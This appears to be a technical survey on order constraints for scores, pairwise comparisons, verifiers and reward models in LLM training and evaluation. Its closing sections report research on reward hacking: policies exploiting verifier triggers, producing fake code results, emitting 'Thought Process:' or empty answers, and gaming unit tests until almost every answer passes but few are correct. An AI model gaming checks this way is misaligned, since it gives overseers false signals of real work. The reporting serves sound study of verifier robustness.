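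The 2023 data give some support for this signal. In a second survey, authors named the paper whose reviews surprised them most. That paper had the largest correction in 79% of 322 cases, the largest disagreement among reviewers in 50%, and the lowest reviewer confidence in 42%. But the corrections come from the authors' own rankings, so this mainly shows that authors are consistent, and a review that surprises them may still be right.

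Hiding the direction of the correction makes the threshold trick less useful. In the example with papers of quality 2, −1 and −1, ranking the best paper last produces corrections of size 2, 1 and 1. The false ranking no longer gets the weak papers accepted automatically, and the best paper receives the most scrutiny.

However, the truthfulness theorem doesn't cover this policy. The theorem assumes that authors care about their adjusted scores, but here the ranking affects only how much attention a paper gets. An author who expects the conference to reject all their papers has little to lose from another review and can use a false ranking to get one.

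Su and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at ICML 2026, and that they expected to report findings later in the year. No results appear to have been published by early December.

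## Pairwise preferences as a constraint on scores

An author's ranking and the reviewers' scores come from different people, but a language-model judge can both rank and score the same answers. Its rankings and scores are often inconsistent. For example, a judge may give answer A 4 out of 5 and answer B 3, but choose B when comparing them side by side.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often scores conflicted with pairwise comparisons on 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers. They counted a conflict if the higher-scored answer lost or tied the comparison, or if two answers with equal scores did not tie. They ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. The conflict rate ranged from 23% for Llama-3.1-70B to 37% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and was 28% for GPT-4o.

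Some of these conflicts arise only because a five-point scale is coarse. Human annotators produce them too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators who gave two answers the same helpfulness rating still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Judges also use only part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judges' scores averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for the answers that people or other models had rejected.

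Coarse scales can't explain strict reversals, where the answer with the higher score loses the pairwise comparison. Such reversals made up 20.15% of pairs in the robot data behind *TrustRoboReward*.

Comparisons have the opposite weakness, because they can suggest a difference where there is hardly any. The two judges that Yagubyan tested often picked a winner between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. On average, it took 11 repeated comparisons for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50.

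*TrustJudge* reduces conflicts by using the judge's probabilities instead of its final replies. For scores, it averages the possible values on a 100-point scale, weighted by their probabilities. For comparisons, it adds up the probability of each verdict over both orders. Suppose a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better and B 20% when A comes first, but gives A 40% and B 50% when B comes first. Each response would win one of the separate verdicts, making a tie, but A wins when the probabilities are added, with 110 to B's 70.

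| Judge | Score–comparison conflicts | Sets of five answers with a contradiction | Comparison accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Consistency improved much more than accuracy, since a judge can be consistently wrong. Some of the accuracy gain may also come from the judge declaring fewer ties, because a tie counts as an error whenever the reference answer isn't a tie.

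### Cycles in a judge's preferences

Comparisons can constrain scores only if they form an order, and the contradictions in the table show that they often don't. How common cycles seem depends on whether researchers count triples or documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would give 25%. But each document had 56 triples, so 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle.

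Judges produce more cycles when they are weaker or when the answers are closely matched. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found contradictory preferences on 4% of instructions when GPT-4-Turbo compared three models of clearly different ability, and on 8% when the three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

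Some contradictions come from the order of presentation. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found a large order bias, but at most 1.7% of the triples that passed its check for this bias were cycles. Others come from ties. In the *TrustJudge* data, most contradictions had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A and C don't tie". Even a careful judge can produce this pattern, because two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

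One way to remove cycles is to reverse as few comparisons as possible. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how incoherent a judge is with a similar count, the fewest changes that would produce a valid ranking with ties. When Gupta and Kumar reversed comparisons this way, agreement with human rankings rose by one pair out of 28 for one judge, fell by one pair for another and stayed the same for two.

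*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) suggests that repairs achieve so little because the comparisons that produce most of the inconsistency often matter least for the overall ranking. These comparisons matter more for correcting scores, because knowing the order of two answers removes the most noise when they are similar in quality.

### Rewriting scores to match comparisons

*TrustRoboReward* assumes that a judge's comparisons are more reliable than its scores. On 1,000 test items, its final model's comparisons had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, while the model's scores had a correlation of 0.42. Comparisons also correlated better than scores for the other models tested.

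GPT-5-mini supplied both the scores and the comparisons for the training data. It compared items only within groups of at most three candidates for the same task. The researchers first tried relabelling the data with the *TrustJudge* method, but 20.46% of pairs were still reversed. TrustJudge adjusts scores and comparisons separately, so nothing forces them to agree.

Their own method, Preference-Ordered Isotonic Score Editing (POISE), keeps the comparisons and changes the scores:

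1. Place the loser of each comparison below the winner and treat ties as equal. Experts relabel any cycles.
2. Arrange the group in a chain, from worst to best, that agrees with these relations.
3. Apply the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to the scores along the chain.
4. Round each result to a whole number from 1 to 5, with halves rounded up.

In one example, items 1 to 4 score 2, 1, 5 and 3. In the comparisons, item 2 loses to item 4, item 4 loses to item 1, and item 1 loses to item 3.

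| | Item 2 | Item 4 | Item 1 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| After pooling | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| After rounding | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Item 1 beat item 4 but had a lower score. Their scores are now equal, which removes the reversal but still doesn't rank item 1 higher. The pair is still in conflict by the *TrustJudge* definition.

Theorem 1 in *TrustRoboReward* applies the basic guarantee for isotonic regression to this method. The theorem assumes that the comparisons rank the items exactly as their true scores do. If the comparisons share a bias, such as a preference for smooth-looking robot movements, the assumption fails and POISE copies the bias into the scores.

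The theorem also doesn't cover the rounding step. Suppose two items have true scores of 1 and 2, and the teacher gives them 3 and 2. Pooling gives both 2.5, which lowers the squared error from 4 to 2.5. Rounding then gives both 3, which raises the error to 5, so the final labels are worse than the teacher's even though the comparison was correct. The researchers suggest choosing the closest whole-number scores that respect the order, which they say would restore the guarantee. It might not in this example, because 3 and 3 are as close to the teacher's scores as 2 and 2. Keeping the fractions would avoid the problem.

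### What the robot experiment tested

POISE changed 5,945 of about 90,000 scores, so the explanations GPT-5-mini had written for those scores no longer matched them. The researchers therefore trained their model in two stages. It first learned to imitate the teacher's comparisons, unchanged scores and their explanations. It then trained on the items with changed scores through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts instead of giving it text to imitate.

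The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters on human-labelled test data. The overall score is the average of the model's scoring accuracy and its comparison accuracy. Consistency is the percentage of pairs on which the model's scores and comparisons agree, under the stricter *TrustJudge* definition.

| Training recipe | Overall | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels, no reinforcement learning | 77.09 | 64.81 |
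| Original comparisons and unchanged scores, no reinforcement learning | 76.59 | 67.08 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on changed scores | 77.96 | 71.90 |

POISE also cut reversals in the training labels from 20.15% to 0%, but its construction guarantees this. Any scores that follow the comparisons have no reversals, even if the comparisons are wrong, and giving every item a 3 would also eliminate reversals. The rise in consistency on new data is better evidence because the model produced those scores and comparisons itself.

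The gain in overall score is small, and its cause is unclear. The baseline had no reinforcement learning, and the POISE recipe did worse than the baseline when that stage was left out. But the model in the middle row wasn't trained on any corrected scores, so its result shows only the effect of leaving out the doubtful scores. Separating the effect of the corrections from that of reinforcement learning would require running the second stage on the same 5,945 items with their original scores. Reinforcement learning doesn't always help, since a recipe that used it on relabelled comparisons instead of scores reached only 75.48 overall.

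In a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, consistency likewise rose from 63.66 to 73.58, while the overall score rose only from 77.21 to 77.46. Consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Applying the *TrustJudge* method to the 4-billion-parameter model's outputs raised its overall score to 78.57 but lowered its consistency to 68.81.

The small groups limit how much noise an order can remove. Even a perfect order leaves 61% of the expected squared error for three equally good items. Larger groups would allow more noise reduction but also more cycles, and having experts relabel those would be expensive if a third or more of the groups had them, as in Gupta and Kumar's data.

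### Order assumptions about preference probabilities

POISE treats each comparison as a fact, whereas reward models usually treat it as a random outcome whose probability depends on the quality of the two answers. A more or less strict order assumption can then apply to those probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry formula is the strictest common choice because it fixes the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C about 90% of the time.

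A looser assumption keeps the scores but leaves the curve unknown:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B)), where Φ never decreases.

In the example, this requires only that annotators prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. It still relates preferences across different sets of answers. Suppose A beats B more often than D beats E, and B beats C more often than E beats F. The score gap between A and C must then be larger than the gap between D and F, so A must beat C at least as often as D beats F.

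Strong stochastic transitivity drops the scores altogether. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then

P(A preferred to C) ≥ max(P(A preferred to B), P(B preferred to C)).

This means that the items have a ranking, and a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. It does not link the win rates among A, B and C to those among D, E and F, so A could beat C 80% of the time while D beats F 95% of the time.

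| Assumption | P(A preferred to C) in the example | What comparisons can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | A constant for each prompt |
| Unknown increasing curve | At least 80% | A constant for each prompt, and the scale of the scores |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80% | Any score gaps |

In theory, the looser assumptions reduce accuracy surprisingly little. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that the probabilities can be estimated at the same rate under strong stochastic transitivity as under Bradley–Terry, ignoring logarithmic factors. If annotators compare every pair among n items once, the average squared error shrinks like 1/n in both cases. The model with an unknown curve is looser than Bradley–Terry but stricter than strong stochastic transitivity, so it has the same rate.

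A rough count shows why Bradley–Terry and strong stochastic transitivity have similar error rates. Bradley–Terry has n unknown scores and about n² outcomes, so its error is about n/n² = 1/n. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if the ranking is known, the probabilities form a grid ordered along both rows and columns. The error of isotonic regression on a two-dimensional grid shrinks like one over the square root of the number of cells, which is also 1/n for n² cells.

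The ranking is unknown, and trying every possible one is impractical because even 20 items have more than 10¹⁸ rankings. Shah and colleagues analysed a fast method that keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of results. It guarantees an error of about 1/√n, which for 100 items is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Later algorithms have narrowed the gap. By contrast, standard software can fit Bradley–Terry quickly.

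### Training without a fixed curve

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) covers training a policy when the curve is unknown. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a set distance of a reference policy π₀, usually the model before this training. With the usual measure of distance, the probability that the best policy π answers prompt x with y is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β), where r is the reward and β depends on the distance allowed.

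Taking logarithms shows that the reward is β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so the probability that they prefer y₁ to y₀ is an increasing function of

t = log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₀|x)/π₀(y₀|x)).

For example, if training doubles the probability of y₁ and halves that of y₀, then t = log 4. This is a monotone single-index model, with t in place of the weighted sum of features. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same t but assumes the Bradley–Terry curve.

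If there are at least three possible answers and the comparisons are varied enough, comparisons alone determine the reward gaps t up to a constant factor. Stretching t and adjusting the curve to match would leave every probability unchanged, but the gaps must also add up, so t for A against C equals t for A against B plus t for B against C. Only multiplying t by a constant preserves all these sums. The constant doesn't matter, because the allowed distance from the reference policy determines how strongly the policy responds to the reward.

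One of Kallus's three methods fits the curve with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The current policy gives each comparison a value of t. The comparisons are sorted by t, and the algorithm finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed choices most likely. Training alternates between updating the policy and refitting the curve. Kallus proves that the exact version of this method approaches the best policy as data accumulate, but does not give a convergence rate. Small changes to the policy can change the pooled blocks abruptly, which makes training harder.

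His other two methods have known convergence rates. One replaces the pooled curve with a smooth one, and the other avoids the curve by ranking comparisons against each other. For simple families of policies, the error of both methods shrinks roughly as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of comparisons. For one family that is more complex, the guaranteed rates are N^(−1/4) for the smooth curve and N^(−1/12) for ranking, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as many comparisons with the smooth curve and 4,096 times as many with ranking.

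Kallus tested the methods on 1,000 simulated comparisons, using a curve that he could gradually distort. When the curve was most distorted, the simulated annotators chose almost at random between answers with similar rewards but almost always recognised a large difference. All the methods did well when the Bradley–Terry curve was correct. As the distortion grew, DPO got worse. The ranking method did too, because its practical version also uses a logistic curve. The pooled curve did worse overall but was robust to the distortion.

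### When no single ranking fits

All three assumptions imply strong stochastic transitivity, so evidence against it counts against all of them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested it on seven language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each model compared every pair within sets of 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities (by population) and 50 isotopes (by half-life). They worded each question four ways and presented each pair in both orders.

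They sorted the items by average win rate and measured, for each triple, how far the probability of preferring the top item to the bottom one fell short of the required minimum. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time, so a rate of 60% is a shortfall of 20 percentage points. The shortfalls were larger than random variation around a single ranking could explain. This held for every model and task even when they fixed the wording and order, so changes in wording or order can't be the whole cause.

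Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. If it uses the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B equally often, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single one. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put nearly all its weight on one ranking. A single consistent ranking can't produce the shortfalls, so they must have another cause in those cases.

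If a judge mixes rankings, forcing its scores to follow one of them removes real disagreement as well as noise. For example, a judge might sometimes favour short answers and sometimes thorough ones. Repeating the comparisons and taking the majority verdict would give a stable order that reflects only the more common preference. Using separate orders for brevity and thoroughness would preserve both preferences.

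### Discarding or combining labels instead

Some methods remove doubtful labels instead of correcting them. *ELSPR* (2025) filters contradictory preferences out of the data used to train judges. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for labels that clash with those of similar answers. It matches the labelled examples with the reward model's predictions and gives each match a penalty, which is higher when the texts differ in meaning or the scores disagree. It then leaves out a chosen share of the examples, those that would have the highest penalties, so they don't affect training.

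The right share of examples to discard varies widely between datasets. Pan and colleagues used software that flags probable labelling errors on five common preference datasets and estimated error rates from 1.4% to 47.8%. Discarding examples doesn't require a ranking and can't spread a wrong comparison to other scores. However, it loses the information in those examples, and an unusual answer with a correct label may look like an error.

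Researchers can also train on both ratings and comparisons without making them agree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* first trains a reward model to predict helpfulness ratings, then trains it further on comparisons, giving strong preferences up to three times the weight of slight ones. This model scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. A model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Unlike pooling, the comparisons can separate answers that had the same rating.

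## Rewards that must rise with verified correctness

A verifier gives a simpler order than pairwise comparisons do. It divides the answers to a prompt into those that pass and those that fail, and no failing answer should score higher than a passing one. A reward model can rank the answers within each group, because the verifier doesn't order them.

Verifiers and reward models have different weaknesses. Training depends on differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, so a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 gives no training signal when all the answers pass or all fail. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight fail 66% of the time. A reward model can still give those answers different scores, but it sometimes scores wrong answers above right ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested a reward model for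 mathematics on groups that contained both passing and failing answers. It scored the passing answer higher in 79% of pairs in the average group, but in 13.7% of groups it did about as well as chance.

### Separate ranges for passing and failing answers

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), gives each class its own range of rewards. If r is the reward model's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the answer's class, the reward is:

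- −α + 2α(r − min)/(max − min + ε) for a failing answer
- (1 − β) + 2β(r − min)/(max − min + ε) for a passing answer

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With α = β = 0.05, failing answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges do not overlap as long as α + β is less than 1.

Isotonic regression can enforce the same order. Suppose a reward model gives two incorrect answers 0.8 and 0.2, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.9. Only the 0.8 and the 0.6 violate the order, so the regression moves both to 0.7. A wrong answer then ties with a right one. HERO prevents such ties by keeping the scores of correct and incorrect answers in separate ranges.

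We can also prevent the tie by requiring every passing answer to score at least a margin δ above every failing one. To compute the fit, we subtract δ from the passing scores, apply isotonic regression and add δ back.

| Method | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Projection | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Projection, δ = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
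| Projection, δ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Projection, δ = 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 1.075 | 1.075 |
| HERO, α = β = 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

A small margin removes the tie, but a large one creates new ties within each class. A margin of 0.9, the size of the gap between HERO's ranges, erases the reward model's ranking and leaves only a pass-or-fail reward. HERO keeps the ranking because it rescales each class instead of moving the scores as little as possible.

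Rescaling ignores how far apart the original scores were. Correct answers with scores of 0.60 and 0.61 would also end up 0.1 apart, so HERO magnifies noise when the scores are nearly equal. Rescaling also isn't guaranteed to reduce squared error, whereas projection with a margin is, provided the true values differ by at least that margin.

The methods also differ when the verifier makes a mistake. Suppose the answer with a score of 0.8 is correct, but the verifier rejected it because of its format. Projection still gives it 0.7, while HERO gives it 0.05. HERO therefore suits a reliable verifier and an unreliable reward model, and plain projection is safer when the verifier makes many mistakes.

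A wide gap between the classes can leave differences within them with little effect on training. Tao and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), whose standard form subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, this leaves the two correct answers 0.2 apart and the two classes about 2 apart. If all the answers fail, however, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it expands HERO's narrow range of rewards to the usual scale. The reward model alone then determines what the policy learns from that prompt.

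*SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to optimise analog circuits, addresses the loss of contrast by normalising validity and performance separately before combining them. Normalising them separately can break the original constraint. For example, if the two parts have equal weight and ten of 16 designs are valid, a valid design that performs far worse than the other nine valid ones can score below the invalid designs.

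### HERO's results

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, because Tao and colleagues expect the policy to learn more from them. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt and σ̄ is its running average, the weight is:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min)/(1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄))).

The paper's main text sets w_min to 0.5, w_max to 2 and k to 5, so a prompt with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. The appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6, which would make that weight 1.7. The weight multiplies every reward in the group, so it can only matter if training skips dividing by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel it.

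Tao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, to imitate 2,000 of its own correct answers, then trained it on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. The first set contained easy-to-verify problems, where a rule-based checker had accepted a generated answer, and the second contained hard-to-verify problems, where the checker had rejected it. The third set was half of each. Some of the rejected answers may have been wrong, so the second set probably mixes difficult problems with ones whose answers are difficult to check.

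In the table, the first number is the average score on four benchmarks whose answers a rule can check. The second is the average on two benchmarks where GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify training | Hard-to-verify training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.1 / 58.9 |
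| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model's two averages were 48.2 and 47.1. HERO had the highest averages in all three settings, but its lead over the better of the other two methods was smallest after training on hard-to-verify problems, where the verifier divides the answers least reliably. The reward model's individual scores on the four rule-checked benchmarks are identical for hard-to-verify and mixed training, which suggests a copying error. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, HERO led on both averages by about 2 to 6 points.

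A better verifier can provide much of the same benefit. Tao and colleagues replaced the rule-based verifier with a language-model judge that answered only yes or no. With mixed training, the judge's two averages were 58.0 and 63.3, within a point of HERO's. But after training on easy-to-verify data, HERO led by almost four points on both averages.

They also removed or changed parts of the method, using Qwen3-4B-Base and the easy-to-verify problems.

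| Reward | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of verifier and reward model | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO, ranking only the failing answers | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

HERO's score of 73.2 comes from a benchmark of 250 problems, with one answer per problem, so the 3.8-point gain from prompt weights is about ten problems and could be chance. The lead of nearly 12 points over a weighted sum is stronger evidence for separate ranges. A weighted sum can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. With weights of 0.1 on the verifier's mark and 0.9 on the reward model's score, the wrong answer that scored 0.8 gets 0.72, and the correct answer that scored 0.6 gets 0.64.

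Ranking only the failing answers accounts for much of the gain, probably because it gives the policy something to learn from when every answer fails. This ranking also relies on the reward model where no passing answer is available to correct it. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model to guide training, its average score rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. The results table lists 79.6% for this method on the same benchmark, so that figure presumably comes from an earlier stage of training.

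### Orders within a solution

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, not just the result. Many classify each step separately as right or wrong. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) instead train a model to rank the steps by Q-value, which they define as the log-odds of reaching the correct final answer from a given step.

Their theorem makes two assumptions about the policy that continues the solution. After a correct step, the next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong, and success is more likely from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one. Under these assumptions, Q-values rise from one correct step to the next and fall from one wrong step to the next. All correct steps have higher Q-values than the starting point, and all wrong steps have much lower ones.

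The proof relies on the current chance of success being the average of the chances after each possible next step, weighted by the steps' probabilities. Suppose the chance is 80% and the next step has a 90% probability of being correct. If a correct step raises the chance to 85%, a wrong step must lower it to 35%, because 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8. Wrong steps change the chance more because they are less likely.

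This argument treats all correct next steps as equally useful, but a valid step that doesn't help solve the problem can lower the chance of success. An error also lowers that chance less for a policy that often notices and fixes its mistakes.

To check the ranking, Li and Li had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct complete 256 partly written solutions, 32 times from each step they tested. The model generally succeeded more than 50% of the time after correct steps and less than 15% of the time after wrong ones.

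Let c₁, c₂, … be the correct steps, let W be the set of wrong steps, and give the starting point c₀ a value of Q = 0. With |C| as the number of correct steps, the loss that Li and Li use in practice is:

−(1/|C|) Σₜ log [ e^Q(cₜ) / (Σ_{s≤t} e^Q(cₛ) + Σ_{w∈W} e^(Q(w)+ζ)) ].

The loss compares each correct step's score with the scores of the starting point, the correct steps before it and all the wrong steps. The margin ζ raises the wrong steps' scores before the comparison. With ζ = 4, a wrong step counts as much in the denominator as about 55 correct steps with the same score, so training pushes the wrong steps' scores far down.

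Li and Li trained the model on Math-Shepherd, a set of automatically labeled solutions. They then used the model to choose among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, scoring each solution by its weakest step. The table shows the percentage of problems where the chosen solution was correct.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution, no selection | Step classifier | Ranking, ζ = 2 | Ranking, ζ = 4 |
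|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

Li and Li highlight the 11.6-point improvement for Llama-3-70B-Instruct with a margin of ζ = 2, but ranking with that margin did slightly worse than the classifier for the other two models. With ζ = 4, ranking beat the classifier by 2 to 8 points. In a separate comparison on slightly less data, removing the margin lowered MetaMath-Mistral-7B's result from 44.6% to 36.4%, while raising it to 16 gave 39.2%.

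The loss omits the theorem's ordering of wrong steps. Including it usually made the results worse. Li and Li attribute this to the training labels, which mark every step after the first error as wrong, whether or not the solution recovers.

In one of the paper's examples, a solution makes a sign error at step 4. The ranking model's estimated chance of success falls from 48% at step 3 to 0.4% at step 4, while the classifier's estimate falls only from 85% to 63%. The ranking model locates the error clearly, but its estimates don't match the theorem exactly. For the three correct steps they are 42%, 49% and 48%, all below the 50% at the starting point, and the third is lower than the second.

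These experiments used the model to select solutions, which is easier than training a policy on its scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including some that trained policies with process reward models. In one, the policy's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 71% to 31%. In another, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, which means much of the gain came from wording rather than reasoning.

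### Progress over time in robot tasks

When a robot completes a task, the timestamps of the video frames give their order of progress without human labels. Developers can train a progress model on pairs of frames with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating the later frame as the winner. They can also label each frame with the fraction of the video that has passed, but this also assumes that the robot progresses at a constant rate. A robot that spends the first 40 seconds of a one-minute task looking for a cloth is not two-thirds finished at that point.

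Time order can also test a reward model, as it did for Kwok and colleagues' grader. A model given the frames in order could produce scores that correlate perfectly with time just by counting the frames, but shuffling them before scoring prevents this.

Backtracking makes the time order wrong, as when a robot clearing a table drops a plate between the second and third of five moments, then recovers and finishes.

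| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| After imposing time order | 0% | 25% | 25% | 60% | 100% |

A model that reports the true progress has a rank correlation of 0.9 with time, while one that only counts frames has a correlation of 1, so the worse model scores higher on the test. Training on time order has the same problem, because it teaches the model to rate the moment after the drop higher than the moment before it. If the robot's reward is the change in progress, dropping the plate should give a reward of −30 points, but after isotonic regression it gives 0.

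We can avoid this with a weaker order that only compares the last moment of a successful attempt with earlier ones. The last moment shows at least as much progress as any other, even if there were setbacks in between. A nearly-isotonic penalty would instead keep part of a large fall in the score. Another option is to get the order from a judge's comparisons, as Wang and colleagues did when they applied POISE to robot data. In failed attempts, time gives no reliable order, and a model trained only on successes may give a high score to any video that runs long enough.

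### Verifiers that reject correct answers

All these methods depend on the order being right, but verifiers sometimes reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives).

Most errors by programs that match mathematical answers are false negatives. Tao and colleagues tested several on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The strictest recognised only 10% of the correct answers, and the best recognised 68% without accepting any wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a much larger audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, often differing only in language, format or notation.

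Training can succeed despite many such errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals and introduced errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical format, the models first learned to avoid the format and then learned the arithmetic. They took longer to reach nearly the same accuracy as with the perfect verifier. However, naturally occurring false negatives can lower the final score. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained with a rule-based checker finished at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a small model rechecked the rejected answers.

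The effect of random errors follows from a short calculation. Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction p of wrong answers and rejects a fraction q of correct ones. The average reward is p for a wrong answer and 1 − q for a correct one, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − p − q.

If J is positive, correct answers still get more reward on average, so the policy should learn in the right direction, but more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 72.0% on MATH500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without the errors. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so J doesn't determine the result by itself.

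### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

False positives are more dangerous when the policy can learn to produce them. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. With a perfect verifier, the larger of their two models answered 85.6% of the problems correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". It fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", because the model began writing code with made-up results instead of doing the arithmetic.

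The error rate at the start of training doesn't predict this damage. A rare trigger can cause a collapse if it is easy to learn and leads the policy away from correct work. In one comparison by Egashira and colleagues, an error pattern with a lower rate caused a collapse, while a similar pattern with a higher rate only made accuracy level off.

Test suites for code also accept wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same model on 250 short Python tasks with two rewards. One used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without a matching gain in ability. On new tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points.

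Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones and found that 48% were wrong. The rest failed because of problems with the generated tests. The share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the model had produced the same wrong outputs before training. The errors were varied, so the policy had no single trick to learn. The experiment covered only small models and 400 training steps.

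The outcome can be very different when a policy has already learned to game the tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), the policy was gaming the tests in 56% of its answers before reinforcement learning began. After training on just 320 answers, the share that passed the tests had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

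Simpler tricks can fool language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that approved 34% of wrong answers to MATH500 problems, while a rule-based checker approved none. In one training experiment, 94% of a policy's answers came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

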